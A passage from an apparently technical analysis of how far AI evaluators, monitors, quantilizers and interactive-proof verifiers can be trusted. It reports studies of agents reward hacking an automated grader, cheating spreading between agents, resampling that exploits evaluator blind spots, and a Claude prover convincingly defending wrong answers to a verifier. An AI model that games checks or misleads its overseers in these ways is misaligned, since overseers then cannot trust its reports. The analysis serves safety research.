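Lu gives an example in which this condition fails. A hidden test consists of one task chosen at random from N, and each of N candidates can solve only one task, a different one for each candidate. Any particular candidate passes with probability 1/N. But each failure rules out one task, so the next candidate is more likely to pass, and a developer who tries all N is certain to find one that passes. The repeated verdicts reveal the hidden task even though the developer never sees it. If a new task were drawn at random for each candidate, the chance that at least one passes would be about 63% for large N.

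The same arithmetic applies when a task has many parts that all have to be right. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) considers a task that splits into three subtasks, each of which splits again, for four levels, making 121 pieces of work. To keep the total error below 1%, each piece may fail at most once in about 12,000 attempts.

### When one error leads to others

An agent that acts over many steps may go on making mistakes after the first one, because it is now in a situation that nobody prepared it for. Researchers in imitation learning, where a policy learns by copying an expert, worked out how much this can cost. Ross and Bagnell (2010) considered a policy that makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in the situations the expert visits. After its first mistake, it may reach situations absent from its training data and fail at every remaining step. If each of the T steps costs at most 1,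 a first mistake costs at most T, and the chance of making one at any given step is at most ε. Adding up over the steps gives

extra cost ≤ T²ε.

An evaluator that a developer has tested only on error-free work has the same weakness. Suppose it checks each step of a coding agent's work and wrongly passes a bad step 0.3% of the time as long as every earlier step is sound. Once a faulty change gets through, later steps build on it, and the evaluator may accept them because they are consistent with the faulty code. In the worst case, every step after the first error is bad. The expected number of bad steps is then about 14 over 100 steps, compared with a bound of 30. Over 1,000 steps it is about 684, and the bound of 3,000 is uninformative because it exceeds the number of steps.

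Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) reduced this growth with a method called DAgger. The learned policy acts, an expert says what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the policy is retrained with those answers added to the training data. ε is then the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches. If one mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most about uTε. With u = 5, this bound is 1.5 units in the 100-step example and 15 in the 1,000-step example. But if a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again.

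Quadratic growth in the extra loss can sometimes be avoided without corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the usual analysis discards information by measuring errors one step at a time. If a run of T steps departs from the expert's behaviour with probability P, the extra loss is at most PT. An error rate of ε per step allows P to be as large as Tε, which raises the bound to εT². They proved that standard training on complete demonstrations can control P directly, and that for some classes of policy the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with T.

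A developer can apply the same idea to labels. If people examine 1,000 complete runs of the deployed agent and find no bad steps, then at most 0.3% of runs contain one, at 95% confidence. The expected number of bad steps in a 100-step run is then at most 0.3, however the errors are distributed within it. People have to examine 100,000 steps to get this bound.

Another way to limit the spread is to repair mistakes before the next step builds on them. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) models an agent whose steps each succeed 95% of the time, with a checker that flags some steps for correction. Without the checker, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time. Suppose the checker catches 80% of the bad steps and the agent repairs three quarters of those. If the checker also flags 5% of good steps, and the agent breaks a fifth of those while trying to correct them, the success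 rate rises to 74%. If it flags 20% of good steps, the success rate falls to 55%, which is worse than having no checker. False alarms can be left out of a safety bound, but they matter here because the agent acts on them.

### Checking again and trying again

A developer whose evaluator is not accurate enough might run it several times. The effect depends on whether the output stays the same.

Suppose that a single check is wrong about a given output with probability at most 1/3, and that repeated checks of that output make independent errors. The majority of N checks is wrong only if the share of wrong verdicts is at least 1/2, which is 1/6 more than expected. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this is at most e^(−2N × (1/6)²), so

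chance that the majority is wrong ≤ e^(−N/18).

Lu proves this bound for any fixed output. With 333 checks, the bound falls below one in 100 million, the rate needed for a million decisions. That is far fewer than 300 million labels, but the proof limits the evaluator's error on every output separately, which is a much stronger premise than a low average error. Repeating the checks removes random errors but not systematic ones, so if an exploit fools the evaluator nine times out of ten, 333 checks will make its acceptance practically certain.

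Drawing a new output after each rejection has a different effect. Let a be the share of draws that pass the evaluator, and b the share that are bad and pass. The system stops at the first pass or after N draws. It reaches draw k with probability (1 − a)^(k−1) and then accepts a bad output with probability b. Summing over the draws gives

chance of accepting a bad output = (b/a) × (1 − (1 − a)^N).

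This equals b with one draw and rises towards b/a with more draws. The table shows the result for an evaluator that passes every good output and 2% of bad ones.

| Share of draws that are good | 1 draw | Up to 10 draws | Up to 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2% | 17% | 63% |
| 0% | 2% | 18% | 87% |

Resampling does little harm on easy tasks, where a good output usually passes first, but on hard tasks most of what eventually passes is bad. If the task is impossible, every accepted output is an error, and a system that keeps trying will almost certainly get one accepted. *Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found a related pattern on two coding benchmarks, where solutions that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models, and more attempts could not make up for this.

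Lu illustrates the difference between the two procedures with a bad output that has a 1/4 probability of passing each check. With three independent checks, the output passes a majority 16% of the time and at least one 58% of the time. Requiring it to pass all three would reduce its chance of acceptance to 1.6%. A developer who reruns a failed check on the same output until it passes therefore weakens the evaluator.

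In the running case, suppose a tenth of the prompts always lead the reference policy to write a harmful reply, and the evaluator passes 3% of those replies. False passes then make up 0.3% of all replies, which is consistent with the labels. If the system redraws flagged replies up to 25 times, the share rises to 5.3%. With no limit on redraws, it reaches 10%, and the evaluator flags none of the replies that users receive, so the safety test would give a perfect result.

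### Shared errors between checks

Many systems require an answer to pass several checks in a row. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how much less the repeated checks help if some wrong answers are harder to catch than others. In the calculation, half of the answers start out wrong, and each check passes all of the right answers and, on average, 30% of the wrong ones. The verdicts of two checks on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

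| Checks passed | Accepted answers that are wrong, if checks are independent | With a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The wrong answers that pass the early checks are the ones most likely to fool the later checks, so each new check removes a smaller share of those left. The error rate therefore falls only as a power of the number of checks, rather than exponentially as it would if the checks were independent. Aksu's 121-part task requires an error rate of one in 12,000, which would take about 300 of these correlated checks but only eight independent ones. If 1% of wrong answers pass every check, adding checks can never bring the share of accepted answers that are wrong below about 1%. Han concludes that developers gain more from adding a different kind of check, such as one that uses another source of evidence,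 than from adding more of the same kind.

These are calculations from a model, but measurements also contradict independence. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined a checker's errors on groups of eight answers that a small Qwen model gave to the same mathematics question. (GRPO is a training method that compares the answers within such a group.) Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight answers gave about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero when the checker only had to ignore formatting differences, such as a degree sign, but ranged from 0.38 to 0.69 when it had to interpret fractions, roots or intervals.

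Shared failures also make majority votes less reliable. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models groups of agents that vote on an answer. If nine agents are each wrong 20% of the time and err independently, the majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. If a shared failure raises every agent's error rate to 80% in a tenth of cases, the majority is wrong in 11.6% of cases, and one unanimous vote in ten is wrong. If the shared failure raises the error rate to 90% instead, almost a quarter of unanimous votes are wrong. Sending only the close votes to a better checker then works less well than sending the same number at random, because the shared failure usually makes most agents agree on the wrong answer, so the vote isn't close.

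Separately designed checks can share a source of error. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two programs for checking a satellite catalogue, both of which imported the same table of status codes. If the table was wrong about a code, both programs made the same mistake. The errors were found only when someone compared the results with the catalogue's own definitions.

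Guo offers a direct comparison between a prediction that assumes independence and a measured result. The example is an assistant that answers questions about financial regulation in 12 steps, with a 3% chance of error at each. Without checking, the chance of at least one error is 31%. Guo then has the assistant produce three candidates for each step and take the majority. The majority can be wrong only if at least two candidates are wrong, which happens with probability at most 3 × 0.03². Over 12 steps, this gives

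12 × 3 × 0.03² = 3.2%.

The thesis reports a measured error of 4.7% and attributes the difference to correlation between candidates. The calculation is correct, but the measurement is weak evidence. Guo gives no sample size and describes the assistant as "a concreteness device", not a deployed product. If the 4.7% came from 14 errors in 300 questions, for example, a 95% interval would run from about 2.6% to 7.7%, which includes the prediction. A per-step error rate slightly above 3% would also explain the gap.

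The example shows how sensitive the prediction is to correlation between the candidates' errors. In a simple model of shared difficulty like Han's, a correlation of less than 0.02 is enough to raise the predicted error from 3.2% to 4.7%. At a correlation of 0.53, the three-way vote would reduce the error only from 31% to about 27%.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Dependence is stronger when agents can see one another's work, because they can learn exploits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, in which agents could cheat on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

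The other experiments support the view that seeing a cheat causes more cheating. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, although such agents rarely cheated when working alone. Some then moved to a new problem with an empty record of shared work, and 70% of those cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen only an empty record.

So an error rate measured on isolated agents may not hold in a group. Among 256 agents, about five would cheat at a 2% rate and about 113 at a 44% rate. A union bound based on the 2% figure would be invalid, because that rate has to hold even after a neighbour has cheated.

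After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated, so catching the cheat did not restore the lower cheating rate. An evaluator can therefore give the right verdict and still leave the next decision riskier if other agents can read the rejected work. The developer could try keeping rejected work out of the shared record.

Sharing information can also help expose an exploit. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that one of 100 Gemini agents working on mathematical conjectures found a flaw in the grader, and that the exploit spread in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents reported the cheating.

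### Average harm and monitoring

Developers can object that most systems do not need to go a million decisions without an error. If mistakes are small and people can correct them, a limit on average harm is enough. Developers can also add up expected harms without assuming that errors are independent. If at most 1.3% of replies are harmful on average, the expected number in a million is at most 13,000. If each costs $2 to correct, the expected cost is at most $26,000, which a business may be willing to pay.

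This reasoning suits harms such as a wrong refund or a rude reply, which do limited damage and which someone will notice and correct. It is less suitable when errors occur together. A hidden flaw might have a 0.3% chance of affecting all million replies and otherwise affect none. The expected number of bad replies would be 3,000, the same as with independent errors at that rate, but the actual number would be either zero or a million. The average is a sufficient guide only if the developer could also withstand a million bad replies.

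Monitoring can limit the damage from a persistent fault. The developer labels a random sample of live replies and stops the system if too many are harmful. Checking an ordinary 95% interval after every label would weaken the guarantee, just as repeated testing does after retraining. The monitor therefore needs a bound that holds over all the checks together, however many there are.

Such a monitor can keep a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the developer will tolerate 1% harmful replies. Each harmful reply in the sample multiplies the score by 5, and each harmless one multiplies it by 95/99, or about 0.96. As long as the chance of a harmful reply stays at or below 1%, whatever happened before, the expected multiplier is at most 1. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring continues. The same argument showed that the true theory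 stays among the plausible ones in the Bayesian guardrail of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues. The developer can stop the system when the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever stopping one that meets the limit.

If the true rate rises to 5%, the score takes between 73 and 112 labels on average to reach 20 from its starting value. With one reply in 1,000 labelled, the system would write roughly 70,000 to 110,000 replies in that time, and about 5% of them would be harmful. A fault that begins later can take longer to detect, because a long run of harmless replies will have lowered the score. Labelling more replies or restarting the score from time to time shortens the delay, but each restart creates another chance of a false alarm.

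A developer who wants fresh evidence of safety at regular intervals can divide the total permitted risk, δ, among the tests, as with repeated retraining. Lu notes that risks of δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on never add up to more than δ, so the guarantee can cover an endless series of tests. If δ is 5% and the limit on false passes is 0.3%, the first test needs about 1,230 labels with no false pass. Each later test needs about 230 more than the one before, so the tenth needs about 3,300.

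Monitoring helps with harms that are tolerable one at a time, show up in the labels and continue long enough for the developer to act. It offers little protection against an action that does irreversible damage the first time, such as deleting the only copy of a hospital's records. For those actions, the chance of at least one failure matters, and the developer can reduce it by allowing fewer such actions. An agent that may take ten of them needs a false-pass rate of one in 1,000 to keep the total risk below 1%. About 3,000 clean labels could establish that rate, if they come from the same kind of decision.

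## Guarantees that ask less of the evaluator

A developer who cannot show that the evaluator is accurate enough on the assistant's replies can look for a guarantee with a weaker premise. The guarantee for pessimistic selection still depends on the evaluator's average error. A quantilizer's guarantee requires no assumption about the evaluator's accuracy, but quantilizing reduces performance somewhat and needs a starting policy that is already much safer than the target. If a verifier has a proven error bound for every false claim, the bound holds under any amount of optimisation, but the verifier works only for precisely stated claims and may reject many true ones.

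### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked.) A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the replies of a reference policy that the developer would be willing to deploy. It then works as follows:

1. Rank the actions by the evaluator's score.
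2. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction f of the trusted distribution.
3. Choose one of them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

The third step divides the probability of each kept action by f, and every other action gets a probability of zero. So no action becomes more than 1/f times as likely. If harm is never negative, then

expected harm = sum of (new probability × harm) ≤ (1/f) × sum of (trusted probability × harm).

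The last sum is the trusted distribution's expected harm. The evaluator decides which actions to keep, but the proof doesn't depend on its accuracy. With f = 0.04, expected harm is at most 25 times that of the trusted distribution, even if the evaluator ranks the most harmful actions first.

Best-of-25 has the same limit of 25, but about 36% of the time it returns a reply from outside the top 4%. A quantilizer never does, so its average score is higher. MIRI reports Taylor's proof that no other strategy with the same limit does better. Sriraman and Block favour picking at random from the top 40 of 1,000 draws, which is a quantilizer applied to a sample.

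In the running case, suppose none of the 1,000 labelled replies from the reference policy was harmful. At most 0.3% of that policy's replies are then harmful, so a quantilizer with f = 0.04 would write harmful replies at most 7.5% of the time. The developer could replace the evaluator without labelling any more replies. But the bound counts all of the reference policy's harmful replies, including those the evaluator would have flagged. If ten of the 1,000 replies were harmful, the bound would be 42%. To keep the quantilizer's rate of harmful replies below 1%, the reference policy's rate must be at most 0.04%. Showing that would take about 7,500 labelled replies, none of them harmful.

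### Where quantilizers fail

A factor of 25 is tolerable for small harms but may be intolerable for catastrophes. Suppose the trusted distribution causes a catastrophe once in a million decisions. Over 40,000 decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4%. With f = 0.04, that chance could be 63%. The developer would also need about three million clean labels to establish the original rate.

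Lowering f makes this worse, and ordinary measurements may not show it. If the highest-scoring action is harmful and has a trusted probability of 0.1%, the quantilizer takes it 2.5% of the time with f = 0.04, 10% with f = 0.01 and always with f = 0.001. The evaluator's average score rises as f falls. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering f will seem to improve performance until a "possibly sudden" failure.

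The factor also multiplies over a series of decisions. A quantilizer that makes five separate choices with f = 0.04 can make a particular sequence of actions 25^5, or about 9.8 million, times as likely. The total expected harm is still at most 25 times the trusted total if each action causes a separate harm, but that limit doesn't apply to harm from a combination of actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but assumes that costs are independent. Choosing among complete plans would restore the factor of 25, though sampling enough plans may be impractical. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, one author calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

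The proof also requires that harm is never negative. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers actions that can also have benefits the evaluator misses. The trusted distribution may look acceptable only because rare benefits offset its harms, and the quantilizer might discard the beneficial actions. If the trusted distribution's average unscored loss is k and no action has an unscored benefit above b, the limit on the quantilizer's average unscored loss at f = 0.04 rises from 25k to 25k + 24b. If the benefits have no limit, only exact imitation of the trusted distribution has a guarantee that holds in every case.

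Carey tested quantilizers trained on human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. In one, a robot was meant to hop forward, but the evaluator rewarded it for leaning forward, so an optimiser learned to lean and fall over. The quantilizers had higher true scores than the optimisers in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with f = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theorem covered only one of the tasks, a pinball game, and the networks trained for it still only approximated a quantilizer. The experiments are therefore better evidence for limiting optimisation than for choosing a quantilizer over imitation.

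### A trusted policy and its imitation

Imitating people may be safe even when imitating a model trained on their behaviour is not. Training penalises such a model heavily for giving a low probability to things people do, but only slightly for giving a small probability to things they never do. If people never take a certain harmful action and the model takes it 0.1% of the time, a quantilizer that can multiply the model's probabilities by up to 25 could take it 2.5% of the time, although the same calculation using the people's own rate would wrongly give zero.

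Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove a related result about the KL penalty in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). They consider an idealised Bayesian model that imitates trusted people. When something unprecedented happens, its training data do not rule out that the people would now behave quite differently, so the model has to give some probability to many simple plans. One such plan is to obtain nearly the maximum reward by any means. The KL divergence needed to follow that plan depends mainly on the length of the program needed to describe the reward and the unprecedented event. It does not depend on how safe the people are, and more training data help only by making unprecedented events more complicated to describe.

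In the proof, a plan that takes 20 extra bits to describe gets at least one millionth of the model's probability. A single quantilized choice among lifelong plans could raise a probability of one millionth to at most 25 millionths. Five separate choices could together multiply it by up to 9.8 million, a limit too high to rule out following the plan every time.

Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with a penalty for diverging from its base model. They found that the tuned model exploited the fact that the base model still assigns some probability to simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks people for help when it is uncertain. It has useful theoretical bounds, but nobody can compute it exactly, and they had no way to test an approximation.

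### Verifiers that hold against an adversary

Quantilizers limit the search for the evaluator's mistakes. Interactive proofs instead limit the mistakes themselves. A powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions before deciding. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, give the two standard conditions:

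- Completeness: some prover can get every true claim accepted with high probability. A completeness error is the rejection of a true claim.
- Soundness: no prover can get any false claim accepted, except with a small probability. A soundness error is the acceptance of a false claim.

Their example concerns two networks of points and lines. The prover claims that the networks differ in more than how their points are labelled. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no information about which one the verifier picked, so any prover has a 50% chance of being right. Over 20 rounds with fresh random choices, the probability that a false claim passes every round is about one in a million.

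Soundness covers every false claim and every prover, including one trained for years against this verifier. Because the bound holds for each false claim separately, it also holds for whichever false claims the policy learns to make, so it needs no coverage coefficient, unlike a limit on average error. However, the prover must not see the verifier's random choices in advance, and the risk of accepting a false claim grows with the number of attempts. With a soundness error of one in a million, that risk is at most 0.01% over 100 attempts.

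Proof checkers offer a stronger guarantee. Lean checks mathematical proofs step by step, and Dafny checks that a program meets a written specification. If the checker has no bugs, its soundness error is zero, so it rejects every false proof no matter how many a model submits.

The practical difficulty is completeness. Shu and colleagues gave language models 100 tasks in which the claim was true and a proof was feasible within the time limit. GPT-5.6 Sol produced an accepted proof in an average of 62 of them, including 16 of the 24 that used Lean, Dafny or a similar tool. In 8 of the 40 tasks with several rounds of questions, it found the right method but still failed. A developer who released only proved outputs would have lost more than a third of these correct answers.

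### Learned verifiers that may never pass a false proof

Most reasoning has no formal checker, so developers train models to check it. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies the trade-offs of requiring perfect soundness from such a model. In its setting, a learner starts with a finite set of candidate verifiers, one of which is always right. The learner judges a series of proofs, which an adversary may choose, and learns the correct verdict after each one.

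If both kinds of error are allowed, the learner can follow the majority of the candidates that have made no mistakes so far. Each wrong majority vote eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so the learner makes at most as many mistakes as the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. A learner that may never pass a false proof has to reject a proof whenever even one remaining candidate rejects it. Each wrong rejection might then eliminate only that candidate. The table shows the worst case for 1,048,576 candidates, using the bounds from Balcan and colleagues.

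| False proofs the learner may pass | Total mistakes in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | at most 1,447 |
| 2 | at most 184 |
| 19 or more | at most 20 |

Each candidate in the set that produces the first row rejects exactly one proof. If the learner is allowed to pass a single false proof, it can accept everything until it makes that mistake, which identifies the correct verifier. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm the mistake does. It would be a minor nuisance in a homework checker, but passing a false safety proof for an irreversible action could cause the harm the verifier was meant to prevent.

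A verifier can also be perfectly sound without raising its worst-case number of mistakes. In puzzles such as ferrying items across a river, it can keep a list of moves known to be legal and reject all others. Each wrong rejection adds a legal move to the list, and the number of wrong rejections stays within the logarithmic limit.

All these results assume that a perfect verifier is among the candidates. If every candidate accepts the same false proof, the learner will accept it too. A learned verifier's soundness therefore depends on this assumption, while Lean's does not. The Bayesian guardrail of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues has a similar requirement, that the true theory have some prior weight.

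### When a person carries out the checks

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replace the verifier's algorithm with a person who sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a correctly executed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the person executes it correctly with probability at least c. A false claim then fails the check with probability at least c(1 − q). So

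chance that a false claim passes ≤ 1 − c(1 − q).

This allows for the worst case, in which every incorrectly performed check passes. With q = 0.5 and c = 0.9, the bound for one round rises from 0.5 to 0.55. If the language model always answers adequately, a true claim is accepted after n rounds with probability at least c^n.

| Rounds | False claim passes all, no human error | False claim passes all, c = 0.9 | True claim passes all, c = 0.9 |
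|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 50% | at most 55% | at least 90% |
| 5 | at most 3.1% | at most 5.0% | at least 59% |
| 10 | at most 0.10% | at most 0.25% | at least 35% |
| 20 | at most 1 in 1,050,000 | at most 1 in 156,000 | at least 12% |

Human error raises the bound on false acceptance nearly sevenfold after 20 rounds, but the bound is still small. The effect on true claims is more serious, because the person has 20 chances to reject one by mistake. To guarantee that 90% of true claims pass 20 rounds, c would have to be about 99.5%. The last two columns assume opposite kinds of mistake, since a person whose mistakes always let claims pass would never reject a true one. A developer who doesn't know which kind of mistake the person tends to make has to allow for both.

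The per-round probabilities multiply only if q and c hold in every round, whatever has happened before and however the model adapts its answers, but the rounds do not have to be independent. If the person tires and c falls to 0.5 for the last ten of the 20 rounds, the limit becomes about 1 in 7,000. An average value of c is not enough. If nine reviewers in ten never make a mistake and the tenth approves everything, the average c is 0.9, but a false claim will get past a randomly chosen reviewer at least 10% of the time, however many rounds there are.

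The condition on c therefore brings back part of the original problem, because a model could give accurate answers in a form that makes people misread them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that c has to cover such tactics, and that nobody has tested whether people can carry out the checks reliably. The bound on q is easier to justify when it comes from the structure of the task. In their main example, an organiser checks randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule. If only one of 100 requirements fails, each check has a 1% chance of selecting it. With c = 0.9, the schedule must pass more than 300 checks to reduce the chance of accepting a bad one to 5%.

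Questioning without prescribed checks has no such bound. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one Claude model (the prover) defended wrong answers to science questions while a smaller one (the verifier) questioned it. The verifier accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers, and 18 of 198 when the prover was told that the verifier was smaller and that it should keep up a convincing defence. The difference could easily be due to chance. On a harder set of questions, where the prover answered normally, the same verifier accepted 32% of the answers that were initially wrong and 25% of those that were right.

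The theorem also covers a single review of a fixed claim. If a model revises each rejected answer and starts again, the risks add up as before. With a risk of 1 in 156,000 per review, the chance of accepting at least one false claim in 1,000 reviews could be 0.64%.

### What the specification leaves out

Even a perfect proof establishes only the claim as written. If a system releases only outputs that pass the check, then

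chance of releasing a harmful output ≤ chance that an output violates the specification and passes + chance that it meets the specification and is still harmful.

Soundness limits the first term but does not affect the second. A program that always returns an empty list meets the specification "the output is in order", and a conference schedule can satisfy every recorded requirement even if the records are wrong. Optimisation can increase the second term just as it increases an evaluator's false passes.

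Defenders of formal methods can reply that people can read a written specification before deployment, compare it with past accidents and correct it, whereas nobody can find a reward model's blind spots by reading its billions of parameters. The specification's meaning also stays the same while the policy changes.

This reply is strongest when the specification is short and refers to things a computer can observe directly, as with a rule that a program may write only to one folder. It is weaker when the specification relies on a model of the physical world, since readers also have to judge whether that model is accurate. It fails if the specification requires a learned cost model to give a score below zero. That requirement is easy to read, but its meaning depends on the cost model, so the developer is back to estimating an evaluator's error. For the running case as a whole, nobody knows how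 to formally define a harmful reply.

A developer can still use a specification for the few actions where a single error would be worst. An agent that manages a hospital's files could be allowed to delete a record only after a program confirms that an identical copy exists elsewhere. This exact comparison would replace the 3,000 clean labels otherwise needed to justify ten deletions, and no amount of training would help the agent get around it. The rule would still allow a deletion when the only other copy is on the same failing disk, but an engineer reading the rule could notice that and add a condition.
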